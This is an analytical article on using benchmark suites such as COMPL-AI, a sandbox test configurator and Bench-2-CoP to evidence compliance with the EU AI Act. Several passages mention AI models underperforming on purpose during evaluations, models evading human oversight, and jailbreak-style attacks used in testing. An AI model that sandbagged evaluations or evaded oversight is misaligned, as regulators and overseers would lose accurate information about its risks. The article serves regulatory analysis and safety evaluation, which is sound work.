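# Automated test suites as evidence that AI systems conform to regulation

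## What regulators accept as evidence of conformity

Automated compliance testing of AI systems matches the clauses of a law or technical standard to benchmarks, runs those benchmarks by machine, and reports the scores under the names of the clauses. One example is COMPL-AI, a suite of benchmarks for the EU AI Act. Developers, software vendors, banks and some regulators already work this way. The output typically shows a percentage next to a heading such as "robustness", and the reader has to work out how relevant that percentage is to what the law requires.

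The EU's AI Act borrows its procedures for proving compliance from existing law on ordinary products. These procedures are called conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. The records people offer to show this, including documents, test results, inspections and audits, are called conformity evidence.

### An ordinary product

Before selling wireless headphones in the EU, a manufacturer must show that they meet the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers health and safety, electromagnetic compatibility and efficient use of the radio spectrum. The directive states these aims in general terms. At the European Commission's request, standards committees write harmonised standards to support the directive, giving engineers limits and measuring methods to follow. A manufacturer that applies these standards may assess the headphones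 itself. Otherwise, it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to examine either the product's design or the manufacturer's whole quality system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC describe this scheme in a technical report on conformity assessment for AI, catalogued as iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Testing provides much of the evidence that a wireless product conforms, because a technician can measure its transmitter's power in milliwatts using the standard's method and compare it with the standard's limit, and every unit produced has the same transmitter. But CEN and CENELEC count testing as only one conformity assessment activity, alongside inspection, validation, verification and certification.

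Testing carries less weight as evidence when the product is software. Under the EU's former medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment, even where the law let them choose product checks instead. According to the report at iTeh Standards, this was because nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the finished product give too little assurance and an assessor has to examine how the maker develops the software and monitors it after sale. The current medical device rules no longer make this compulsory, but the report says no software maker was known to have gone back to product checks.

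### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a listed use. Some Annex III systems are not considered high-risk because they only do preparatory work for a human decision, but an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*.

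*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists what the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, has to demonstrate: a risk management system (Article 9), governance of the training and test data (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logging of events (12), transparency towards the organisation that will use the system (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Benchmarks fit Article 15 best, and can help with bias in the data under Article 10. They are of little use for showing whether the manual is adequate or whether a recruiter can actually overrule the software. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds that the provider chooses in advance and that suit the intended purpose, meaning the use and conditions the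 provider specifies for the system.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page has the rules on who carries out the assessment. The dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider alone, by internal control (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
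| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body (Annex VII) | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, and safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and, for regulated products, 2 August 2027. Legislators postponed them mainly because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. A hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The high-risk requirements do not yet bind anyone, so a score published under one of them today does not show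 compliance with a binding requirement.

Under internal control, as described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its own work without any outsider taking part. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The Commission can move hiring tools and the other systems listed with them to the stricter procedure, taking into account how well internal control has worked.

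Under *Annex VII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It can require further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters on a reasoned request, but only after all other reasonable means have fallen short. The body then issues a certificate or refuses one, giving detailed reasons. Neither Annex VI nor Annex VII sets a pass mark, so someone has to judge the file that contains the test results.

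This scheme used to be weaker for AI inside regulated products. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026), written by staff of the German Accreditation Body, mapped the procedures in the product laws and found that many include no mandatory audit of the quality management system, so an assessor could pass over how the company develops its AI. The paper used the Act's text as it stood before the summer. The European Parliament and Council have since rewritten the relevant paragraph of Article 43 to require an assessment of the quality management system for these products too. This brings the Act closer to the practice of medical device assessors, who examine the maker of software as well as the product.

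### The presumption of conformity

A provider who has to prove "appropriate" accuracy or "adequate" documentation cannot be sure in advance what an authority will accept. Harmonised standards reduce that uncertainty. Under Article 40 (given as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), a system is presumed to conform to the Act if it conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the requirement in question. An authority can still challenge such a system, but it then has to show what is wrong with it.

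Passing a benchmark suite does not by itself create a presumption of conformity, even if the suite's makers have mapped every test to an article of the AI Act and hundreds of companies run it. To create one, a standards committee would have to write the suite into a harmonised standard, presumably with pass marks, and the Commission would have to cite that standard in the Official Journal. (Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing, would have the same effect.) Even then, the presumption would extend only to the requirements that the standard covers. Cybersecurity has a separate rule, which does not depend on benchmark scores either. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital elements, a high-risk system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements already counted, under certain conditions, as meeting the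 cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 regulation only repeated that rule in the AI Act to make it more visible.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies had by October 2026 published only one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

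General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems, have been subject to separate obligations since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, according to the regulation's recitals.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may demonstrate conformity in other ways, including with benchmark scores. The provider must then explain why those scores are relevant to the requirement, and an authority may find the explanation unconvincing.

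### Benchmarks in Article 15

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, made for comparing models. A hiring benchmark might hold 1,000 old job applications, each with an experienced recruiter's label of "suitable" or "unsuitable", and count how often the software's answer matches the label. A test suite is a collection of benchmarks or simpler checks that runs automatically and reports its results together. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, developers can compare results with each other and rerun the whole suite after every change for very little money.

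Article 15(2), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for measuring the levels of accuracy and robustness that the article requires. The paragraph does not name a benchmark, oblige providers to run one or give a result any legal effect. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no pass mark against which a buyer could compare that figure.

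The European Commission's *Recital 74* page draws a comparison with legal metrology, the law on weighing and measuring instruments. The comparison is helpful partly because it shows how testing AI systems can differ from testing instruments. An inspector can test a shop's scales with a reference weight of known mass, but there is no equivalent for a hiring tool, because an applicant's suitability is always somebody's opinion or a guess about the future. Legal and research terms also differ. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines Article 15 against the machine learning literature to narrow that gap, and aims to inform, among other things, the future benchmarks of Article 15(2).

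### From clause to decision

Getting from a law to a score takes a series of substitutions. Someone interprets a clause as a more specific requirement, then chooses a measurable property to represent the requirement, a benchmark to test for it, and a metric to summarize the results. Often they also combine several metrics into one score. A reader then makes a decision based on the result. Part of the clause's meaning can be lost at each step, which is easiest to see by following one clause and one product.

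The product is an invented tool that sorts applications for nursing posts and passes the promising ones to a recruiter. The chosen clause of Article 15(1) requires the tool to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. This choice leaves out robustness and cybersecurity, which the same paragraph also covers. The requirement of consistency over time is also easy to drop, since a benchmark run is over in an hour.

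The next step is the interpreted requirement. Appropriate accuracy for this tool could mean that at least 95 of every 100 suitable nurses reach the recruiter. It could also mean that the recruiter wastes little time on unsuitable ones, or that the tool does no worse than the human sorter it replaces. These are different duties, and failing at each harms different people. Choosing between them is a legal and moral decision, but an engineer usually makes it. An interpretation can also be too easy to satisfy. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes/no check on whether the system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits". This check is sensible, but on its own it would pass a tool with a documented error rate of 40 per cent, because it doesn't cover whether the accuracy is appropriate.

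A computer cannot observe suitability, so the provider needs to measure something else in its place. Providers usually choose agreement with past recruiters' decisions, because those records exist. If those recruiters marked down applicants with foreign diplomas, a tool that does the same will score as accurate. Later job performance might be a better measure, but the hospital has no performance records for the good nurses it turned away.

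The benchmark is then a particular set of applications, perhaps from one hospital group, in one language, and from before the last change in nursing qualifications. The applications may have leaked into the training data of the model under test, in which case the score partly reflects memorisation. Benchmarks also mostly test a model, whereas the Act regulates a system. In the nursing tool, the model works alongside a program that reads CVs, a set of instructions, a cut-off chosen by the customer and a hurried recruiter. The model can do well while the system does badly, for instance because the CV reader garbles every two-column file.

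The choice of metric can change which tool scores higher. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 applications, of which 50 are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody is useless, but it is right 950 times and so has an accuracy of 95 per cent. A second tool passes 40 of the 50 suitable applicants along with 80 unsuitable ones. It is right in 40 + 870 = 910 cases, an accuracy of 91 per cent. Recall, the share of suitable applicants that a tool finds, is 0 per cent for the first tool and 80 per cent for the second. The second tool's precision, the share of its picks that are suitable, is 40 out of 120, or 33 per cent, which a recruiter may or may not find acceptable. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from aai-institute, refers providers to an ISO specification that surveys such metrics for classification tasks. The provider still has to go back to the interpreted requirement to judge which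 metric suits the purpose.

An aggregate score can hide a failure. Suppose the tool scores 0.96 on ordinary applications, 0.93 on applications with spelling mistakes, and 0.51 on applications from people returning after a career break. The average is 0.80, which looks respectable. Averaging lets good results in one area offset bad results in another, which the Act does not allow. A provider cannot use good logging to make up for poor human oversight, or excellent handling of spelling mistakes to make up for shutting out returning mothers.

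After seeing "Accuracy (Article 15): 80%" in a report, a hospital may decide to buy the system, a compliance officer may sign off on it, and an investor may stop asking questions. Readers can easily mistake the figure for "80 per cent compliant", which has no meaning in the Act. They also can't see most of the choices behind the figure unless the provider has documented them and the reader has time to look.

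### Failing, passing and conforming

Readers of test reports tend to confuse three claims that need quite different evidence: that the system failed a test, that it passed the test, and that it conforms to the regulation.

A failure on particular tasks by a particular version of the system can be enough to stop a sale. If the nursing tool discards every application with an accented letter in the name, the provider has a defect to deal with, however good the other scores are. The reader still has to check the test, because the labels may be wrong or the tasks may lie outside the intended purpose. Doing badly in Portuguese does not put a tool sold for German-language applications in breach. But if the test is sound and the tool will encounter the case in use, an assessor can learn more from a single bad result than from many good ones.

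A pass is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the benchmark includes 300 suitable applicants and the tool wrongly rejects none of them. A tool that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of suitable applicants would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing this result. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result is consistent with a tool that rejects one suitable nurse in a hundred. This calculation assumes that the 300 were drawn at random from the applications the tool will receive, and a pass sets no limit on the error rate for any other kind of application.

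To conform, an AI system must meet Articles 9 to 15 together, for its intended purpose and throughout its life. A test suite can provide part of the evidence, mainly for Article 15. The rest comes from documents, the quality management system, and observing whether recruiters ever overrule a hiring tool's ranking in practice. A notified body or, for a hiring tool, the provider must also assert conformity in its own name. The notified body does this in a certificate. The provider does it in a declaration of conformity, after an internal control in which it chose the tests and judged the results itself.

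## COMPL-AI: the EU AI Act translated into benchmarks

COMPL-AI is an open-source suite that tests large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) and reports the scores under headings taken from the AI Act. Three organisations released it in October 2024: the university ETH Zurich, the Sofia research institute INSAIT, and LatticeFlow AI, a company founded by ETH researchers. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) explain how they translated the Act into tests and give results for twelve models.

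The COMPL-AI researchers argue that the law needs measurable terms. Legislators deliberately write in general language, partly to leave judges some discretion, so engineers can't tell which metric to use or what level to reach. Their example is the phrase "appropriate traceability and explainability" in Recital 27. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how well an explanation of an LLM's output matches what the model did, and the Act doesn't define how much explanation is appropriate. In Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, co-author Robin Staab says that without a standard interpretation of such terms, developers can't know whether their models comply. The complaint was fair in 2024 and largely still is, since most of the European standards are unfinished.

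COMPL-AI states in a first-page footnote that the suite "is not an official auditing software for EU AI Act compliance" and that its results should not be read as legally binding. It later adds that the scores cannot be turned into conclusions about whether a model complies until official standards exist.

### From six principles to 27 benchmarks

COMPL-AI takes its top-level categories from Recital 27 of the Act. Recitals introduce an EU law and explain its aims, but they impose no duties of their own. Recital 27 lists seven ethical principles that an expert group set up by the Commission wrote in 2019. COMPL-AI uses six of them and leaves out accountability, because the Act names it without defining it. It then identifies requirements in the Act that can be expressed as properties of an LLM and files each one under a principle.

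This produces eighteen technical requirements. Twelve of them have a total of 27 benchmarks. Of the other six, two have no test, two summarize the other scores, and two are forms for the provider to fill in.

| Principle | Technical requirement | Main provisions cited | What the suite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None | Nothing |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability | Articles 15, 55 | 5 benchmarks |
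| | Cyberattack resilience | Articles 15, 55 | 2 benchmarks |
| | Corrigibility | Article 7 | No test |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data suitability | Article 10, Annex XI | 2 benchmarks |
| | No copyright infringement | Article 53 | 1 benchmark |
| | User privacy protection | Article 2 | 1 benchmark |
| Transparency | Capabilities, performance and limitations | Articles 13, 51, 53 | 5 benchmarks |
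| | Interpretability | Articles 13, 14 | 2 benchmarks |
| | Disclosure of AI presence | Article 50 | 1 benchmark |
| | Traceability | Article 50 | 1 benchmark |
| | Explainability | Article 13 | No test |
| | Summary of risks | Articles 9, 27 | Summary of scores |
| | Summary of evaluations | Articles 53, 55 | Summary of scores |
| | General description | Articles 11, 53 | Form |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias | Articles 10, 15 | 3 benchmarks |
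| | Absence of discrimination | Article 10, Annex IV | 2 benchmarks |
| Social and environmental well-being | Environmental impact | Articles 40, 95 | Form |
| | Harmful content and toxicity | Recitals 75, 110 | 2 benchmarks |

COMPL-AI tests a model in isolation to avoid assuming access to the rest of a system. In a product like the nursing tool, its benchmarks would cover only one component.

COMPL-AI also pools the duties that the Act places on high-risk systems, on general-purpose models, and on the most capable general-purpose models (those "with systemic risk"), on the grounds that one LLM may fall into several of these categories. Each requirement is tagged so that users can find the ones that apply to them, but the published averages don't separate scores by tag. If a start-up builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the start-up must comply with Article 15 and the other company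 with Article 53, but a COMPL-AI average combines scores for both.

### Comparing the tests with the clauses

COMPL-AI's benchmarks match Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, most closely. One of the five robustness benchmarks takes 500 multiple-choice questions, changes each in ten ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, dialect or filler words, and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. In another, the model sees a film review with its correct label, positive or negative, and must then label a slightly edited version with the opposite meaning. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labelled only 12 per cent of the edited reviews correctly. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so the model was probably copying the first label. This result would matter to a company planning to sort customer complaints with Mistral-7B, whatever the law requires.

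The cybersecurity benchmarks cover less of their clause, Article 15(5). They rely on attacks that a user types in, many of them written by players of an online game whose aim was to trick a model into revealing a password. Article 15(5) also covers data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components). COMPL-AI omits those words when it quotes the paragraph, and none of its benchmarks tests for either.

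**Human oversight.** COMPL-AI derives no technical requirement from the first principle, which it describes as an informal demand on society and on whole systems. But Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. COMPL-AI quotes one item from this article under interpretability. It also says that for other system-level duties it tests the model's part as best it can. It could have tried that here, for instance by checking whether a model stops partway through a task when a user tells it to. Perhaps no test of the model alone would be worth much, but then the results should list human oversight as untested. They leave it out, and the averages cover only the other five principles.

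COMPL-AI derives a corrigibility requirement from the EU AI Act that the Act doesn't contain. AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. COMPL-AI cites Article 7, under which the Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk systems in Annex III. When it does so, the Commission has to consider, among other things, how easily people can correct or reverse outcomes in that area of use. A bank can reconsider a loan it refused, for example, while a wrongly treated patient may not recover. Article 7 guides the Commission and puts no duty on providers. COMPL-AI presents corrigibility more as a way to avoid reclassification than as an obligation, and it has no benchmark for it, so corrigibility affects no score. The requirement may still have confused readers. The newsletter The Batch, in *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, explained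 it as "whether an AI system can be altered to change harmful outputs", which is a property of the model rather than of the outcomes of its use.

**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify who could be harmed and how, decide what to do about it, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. COMPL-AI turns this into a "Summary of Risks", which repeats the scores for robustness, bias, fairness and so on. Those scores could inform the process, but a hospital can't tell from a robustness score of 0.53 whether anyone at the provider considered the good nurses the tool would miss. COMPL-AI also cites Article 27, on assessing effects on fundamental rights, but that article binds certain deployers, such as public bodies, rather than providers.

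**Disclosure of AI.** For Article 50(1), COMPL-AI uses 74 yes/no questions, written by ChatGPT, that a model should answer by denying that it is human. Some are plain and some are misleading, such as "Can you verify your human status?" The score is the share of correct denials. A model that claims to be human has a fault worth fixing, but the score doesn't settle whether a system complies, because Article 50(1) requires providers to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI. A website that disclosed this in a line of text above the chat window would probably comply even if it ran on Yi-34B, which gave the right answer only 36 per cent of the time. Claude 3 Opus answered every question correctly, but a company could still give it a human name and a photograph, and customers who never thought to ask would go on believing that they had reached a person.

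**Interpretability.** Articles 13 and 14 require that people using a high-risk system can interpret its output. The authors consider the existing methods for looking inside LLMs too limited for realistic use, so they measure calibration instead, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Their metric, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

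ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If a model is 80 per cent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, that group has a gap of 0.20. In one of the two benchmarks, the model answers trivia questions and is then asked whether each answer was correct. In the other, it identifies films from strings of emoji.

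A recruiter could use a well-calibrated confidence figure, but it would not explain why the tool ranked one nurse above another. An inaccurate model can also be well calibrated. If it guesses among four options and reports 25 per cent confidence each time, its expected calibration error is about zero. COMPL-AI acknowledges that the metric misses parts of interpretability.

**Discrimination.** One fairness benchmark asks the model to predict, from a person's details, whether they earn more than a certain amount, and compares the results for men and women. A model that put everyone in the same income bracket would get a perfect 1.00, because it would treat both sexes identically. Mistral-7B and Yi-34B both scored 1.00, but COMPL-AI doesn't report how accurate their predictions were, on the grounds that other benchmarks cover ability. The second benchmark asks for 20 films by a given director,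 adds a detail such as the user's religion, and measures how much the list changes. Mistral-7B scored 0.02. Its average across the two benchmarks is 0.51, which is of little use to a lender trying to judge whether the model would lead it to break discrimination law.

### The 2024 scores

All twelve models are long out of date, and their scores are now interesting mainly for how COMPL-AI combined them. Nine were open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The other three, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were closed, and COMPL-AI took some of their capability scores from the companies' own reports. It ran up to 23 benchmarks on each model. The smaller, older models did poorly on robustness. Every model scored at least 0.96 on harmful content, and none scored above 0.63 on discrimination.

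Some of the figures carry no information about the models. Every model scored 1.00 on user privacy. The test gives a model a person's name from a public text collection and checks whether it can complete the person's email address. Without access to the training data, the authors could not know which personal details a model might have memorised, and they write that current benchmarks fail to detect memorisation in any of the models. Their copyright test, which tries to get models to recite passages from books in the same collection, produced scores between 0.98 and 1.00 and has the same weakness. (What Article 53 asks of providers is a copyright policy, which is a document.)

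Every model scored 0.00 on traceability. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect. COMPL-AI looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, but no model offered one that could be tested. COMPL-AI could not score training data suitability.

The privacy and traceability results still count towards the overall scores. Mistral-7B's overall score of 0.72 is the average of its scores for the five remaining principles, in the order of the table above:

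(0.40 + 0.99 + 0.61 + 0.64 + 0.98) / 5 = 3.62 / 5 = 0.72

The 0.99 comes entirely from the privacy and copyright tests, which found almost no problems in any model. The other four scores average 0.66, so including the 0.99 raises the overall average by 0.06.

The 0.40 is itself an average of 0.53 for robustness and 0.27 for cyberattack resilience. If every attack on Mistral-7B had succeeded, the 0.27 would have been 0, but the model's overall score would have fallen only to 0.70. If its maker had then added a watermark that scored 0.54, the overall score would have returned to 0.72. The Act does not allow machine-readable marking (Article 50(2)) to make up for poor resilience to attacks (Article 15(5)).

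COMPL-AI uses a simple average because the Act never ranks its requirements by importance. The lack of a ranking is a good reason not to give any requirement extra weight, but it doesn't justify letting a high score on one requirement offset a low score on another. The average also weights the requirements unequally, because each principle counts for a fifth of the total regardless of how many scored requirements it has. Cyberattack resilience, one of two scored requirements under its principle, therefore counts for a tenth, and traceability, one of four, for a twentieth. Harmful content is the only scored requirement under its principle and counts for a fifth, although COMPL-AI cites only recitals in support of it.

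Elsewhere, the paper averages over the requirements directly, which gives Mistral-7B 0.68 instead of 0.72 and ties it with the larger Yi-34B. Averaging by principle puts Yi-34B ahead, 0.75 to 0.72. If no requirement outranks another and a provider has to meet them all, the lowest score would be a better summary than either average. That score is 0 for all twelve models because of the missing watermarks.

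COMPL-AI's firmest legal conclusion is that no popular model meets even the Act's non-technical requirements, because providers disclose too little about their training data and methods, and that nobody could therefore build a lawful high-risk system on top of one. This conclusion is based on what providers had published, not on benchmark results. The tested models' overall scores, which fall between 0.72 and 0.84, give no indication that the paper considers all of them non-compliant.

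That conclusion may be too strong. The duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in 2024, and much of the required documentation goes to authorities on request or to companies building on the model, without becoming public. COMPL-AI acknowledges that providers might show better compliance by giving regulators information that they keep private.

### How a research tool became a "checker"

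In INSAIT's launch statement (2024), a European Commission spokesperson welcomed the study and its platform "as a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". Reuters' *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) also reported the welcome, with the caveat that the Commission cannot verify external tools. But the headline called the suite a checker, and the article mentioned fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The Act reserves those fines for prohibited practices, which COMPL-AI doesn't test for.

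Other coverage went further. Euronews (2024) described the scores as a way to determine how models comply with the law. ETCentric (2024) ran the headline *‘EU AI Act Checker’ Holds Big AI Accountable for Compliance*, although holding companies accountable is a regulator's job. The Batch pointed out that LatticeFlow AI has no legal standing to interpret the Act and that the framework sets no thresholds for compliance, but ended by welcoming "a largely automated path to demonstrating compliance", which scores without thresholds cannot provide.

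Press reports gave higher averages than the paper. Reuters reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average on LatticeFlow AI's leaderboard, 0.89, and that the models from five named developers all averaged at least 0.75. In the paper, Claude 3 Opus averages 0.82, second to GPT-4 Turbo at 0.84, and several models fall below 0.75. The Batch also noticed the mismatch, and gave both leading models 0.89. The higher averages probably leave out traceability, on which every model scored zero in the paper. Excluding that score from the paper's figures raises both leading models to 0.89 and all twelve models above 0.75.

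COMPL-AI's makers contributed to the confusion. Guldimann and colleagues write that their main aim is to let providers assess their own models, not to present a public leaderboard. But by December 2024, LatticeFlow AI was running one called the "EU AI Act Compliance Leaderboard".

Two months later the company used the suite on two small models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made by further training models from Meta and Alibaba. LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) cites as evidence that the models ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and below average for bias, and did worse on both than the models they came from. INSAIT called the gaps "serious". The comparison with the original models is useful because it suggests that DeepSeek's training made them easier to attack. But a low rank only shows that other models scored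 higher. A compliance gap is a shortfall from a legal requirement, and nobody had set the level that the Act requires.

No model provider appears to have cited its own COMPL-AI score as evidence of conformity. When Reuters asked for comment, Meta and Mistral declined, and the other three developers did not immediately respond. The classification has been used more widely than the scores, including by a bank in its internal approval process.

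The suite has changed a good deal since 2024. As of March 2026, the page hosting its code, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, described a rebuilt version. Some benchmarks now judge the model's written answer instead of the probabilities it gave each option, and the makers warn users not to compare old and new scores, even on the same benchmark. A model's score could therefore change even if the model and the law stayed the same. The makers also plan to cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bench-2-CoP* found that existing benchmarks leave much of it uncovered.

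The new version's task list no longer includes tests for privacy, copyright, training data or watermarking. Dropping a privacy test on which every model gets full marks is an improvement, as long as readers don't assume the duty has gone too. Human oversight is still the first principle listed and still has no test. Nine of the 27 tasks measure general capability, such as competition mathematics and programming, although the 2024 paper criticised developers for concentrating on capability.

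LatticeFlow AI (2026) has since announced a commercial successor to COMPL-AI called AI Atlas, a registry of laws and standards linked to tests. Its chief executive, Petar Tsankov, said that the registry maps "every requirement" to a test that a computer can run. At launch, however, the only part of the AI Act listed was Article 15, which suits benchmarks best.

### Choosing tests for each system

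In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) object that COMPL-AI is a fixed suite, which runs the same tests on a hiring tool and a medical chatbot. They nevertheless consider it the closest existing work in how well it is grounded in the Act. Their open-source software lets an assessor assemble a different set of tests for each system. The team works in Luxembourg, mostly at the country's Institute of Science and Technology.

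COMPL-AI was built for regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company tests an AI system under a national authority's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have a sandbox by August 2027. When a company finishes, the authority writes an exit report, which Article 57 of the Act lets the provider use when demonstrating conformity. Notified bodies and market authorities must take the report into account in the provider's favour, but a COMPL-AI score has no comparable standing.

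The process starts with a questionnaire about the system's use, in which the provider or tester describes the sector, the people affected, the level of risk and the properties to assess. An LLM turns the answers into a standard profile. Users can correct the profile by hand, because the LLM sometimes gets the sector wrong or describes the affected groups in too little detail. The authors have not measured how often this happens. A technical tester then consults the provider and picks tests from a catalogue. The software stores all results, including those of manual checks, in a common format and produces reports for different readers. The catalogue has only ten sets of tests so far, covering the safety and robustness of LLMs and the performance of older kinds of machine learning.

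When tests are chosen for each system, a provider that helps choose them can leave out the ones it expects to fail. Buscemi and colleagues note that an assessment can then look good "through omission rather than misreporting". COMPL-AI largely avoids this problem. In their partial remedy, the authority can require a minimum set of tests, and the final report records what the tester selected, so the authority can see what was not tested. Buscemi and colleagues leave open who should make the final selection.

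They have tried part of the software in one pilot, on a chatbot from an Italian start-up that helps companies write data protection assessments in English, French and Italian. The testers used StrongReject, an existing benchmark of prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules. They also wrote a test for the pilot, to check how well the chatbot completed the assessments in different languages and with different underlying models. A fair number of the StrongReject attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and a second run went better, though the paper gives no figures. The second test could not be part of a fixed suite, because it measures the one job that customers would buy this product to do.

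The pilot did not try out the questionnaire or the profile, so nobody yet knows whether they lead testers to the right tests. The technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently, and the legal experts had to judge how much the remaining risk mattered. The report on the chatbot included their assessment alongside the scores, and the pilot's organisers attached that report to the official exit report.

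## Bench-2-CoP: how much of the EU's code for general-purpose AI benchmarks cover

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks that a model makes possible. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in six benchmarks relate to the model characteristics that the code lists as possible sources of such risks. They found more than 100,000 questions on hallucination (the tendency to present false information as fact) and none on evading human oversight.

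### What the code requires

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, which came out in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signing the code is voluntary, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

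A company that signs the code must identify the systemic risks of its model, always including these four: loss of human control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could come about, evaluates the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using capability tiers that it defines itself, plus a safety margin. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

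Benchmarks are among the evaluation methods the code suggests. Others include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Whatever methods a company chooses, it must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

The appendices, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, set conditions that a downloaded benchmark won't meet by itself. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, using at least as much skill as the attackers in the risk scenario, and reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the company can't find any or the model is no riskier than an earlier one. The company's report must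 include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can read what the model did.

The code has two smaller uses for automated benchmarks. During development, companies can run them at set points to find out whether a fuller assessment is due. Companies can also use them to help argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of both general capability and capabilities specific to the risk, and there must be no materially different risk scenario or other reason to think the risk has grown. The company can then skip the outside evaluators. Because low scores support the company's argument, a benchmark that fails to detect a dangerous capability helps the company.

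### Enforcement since August 2026

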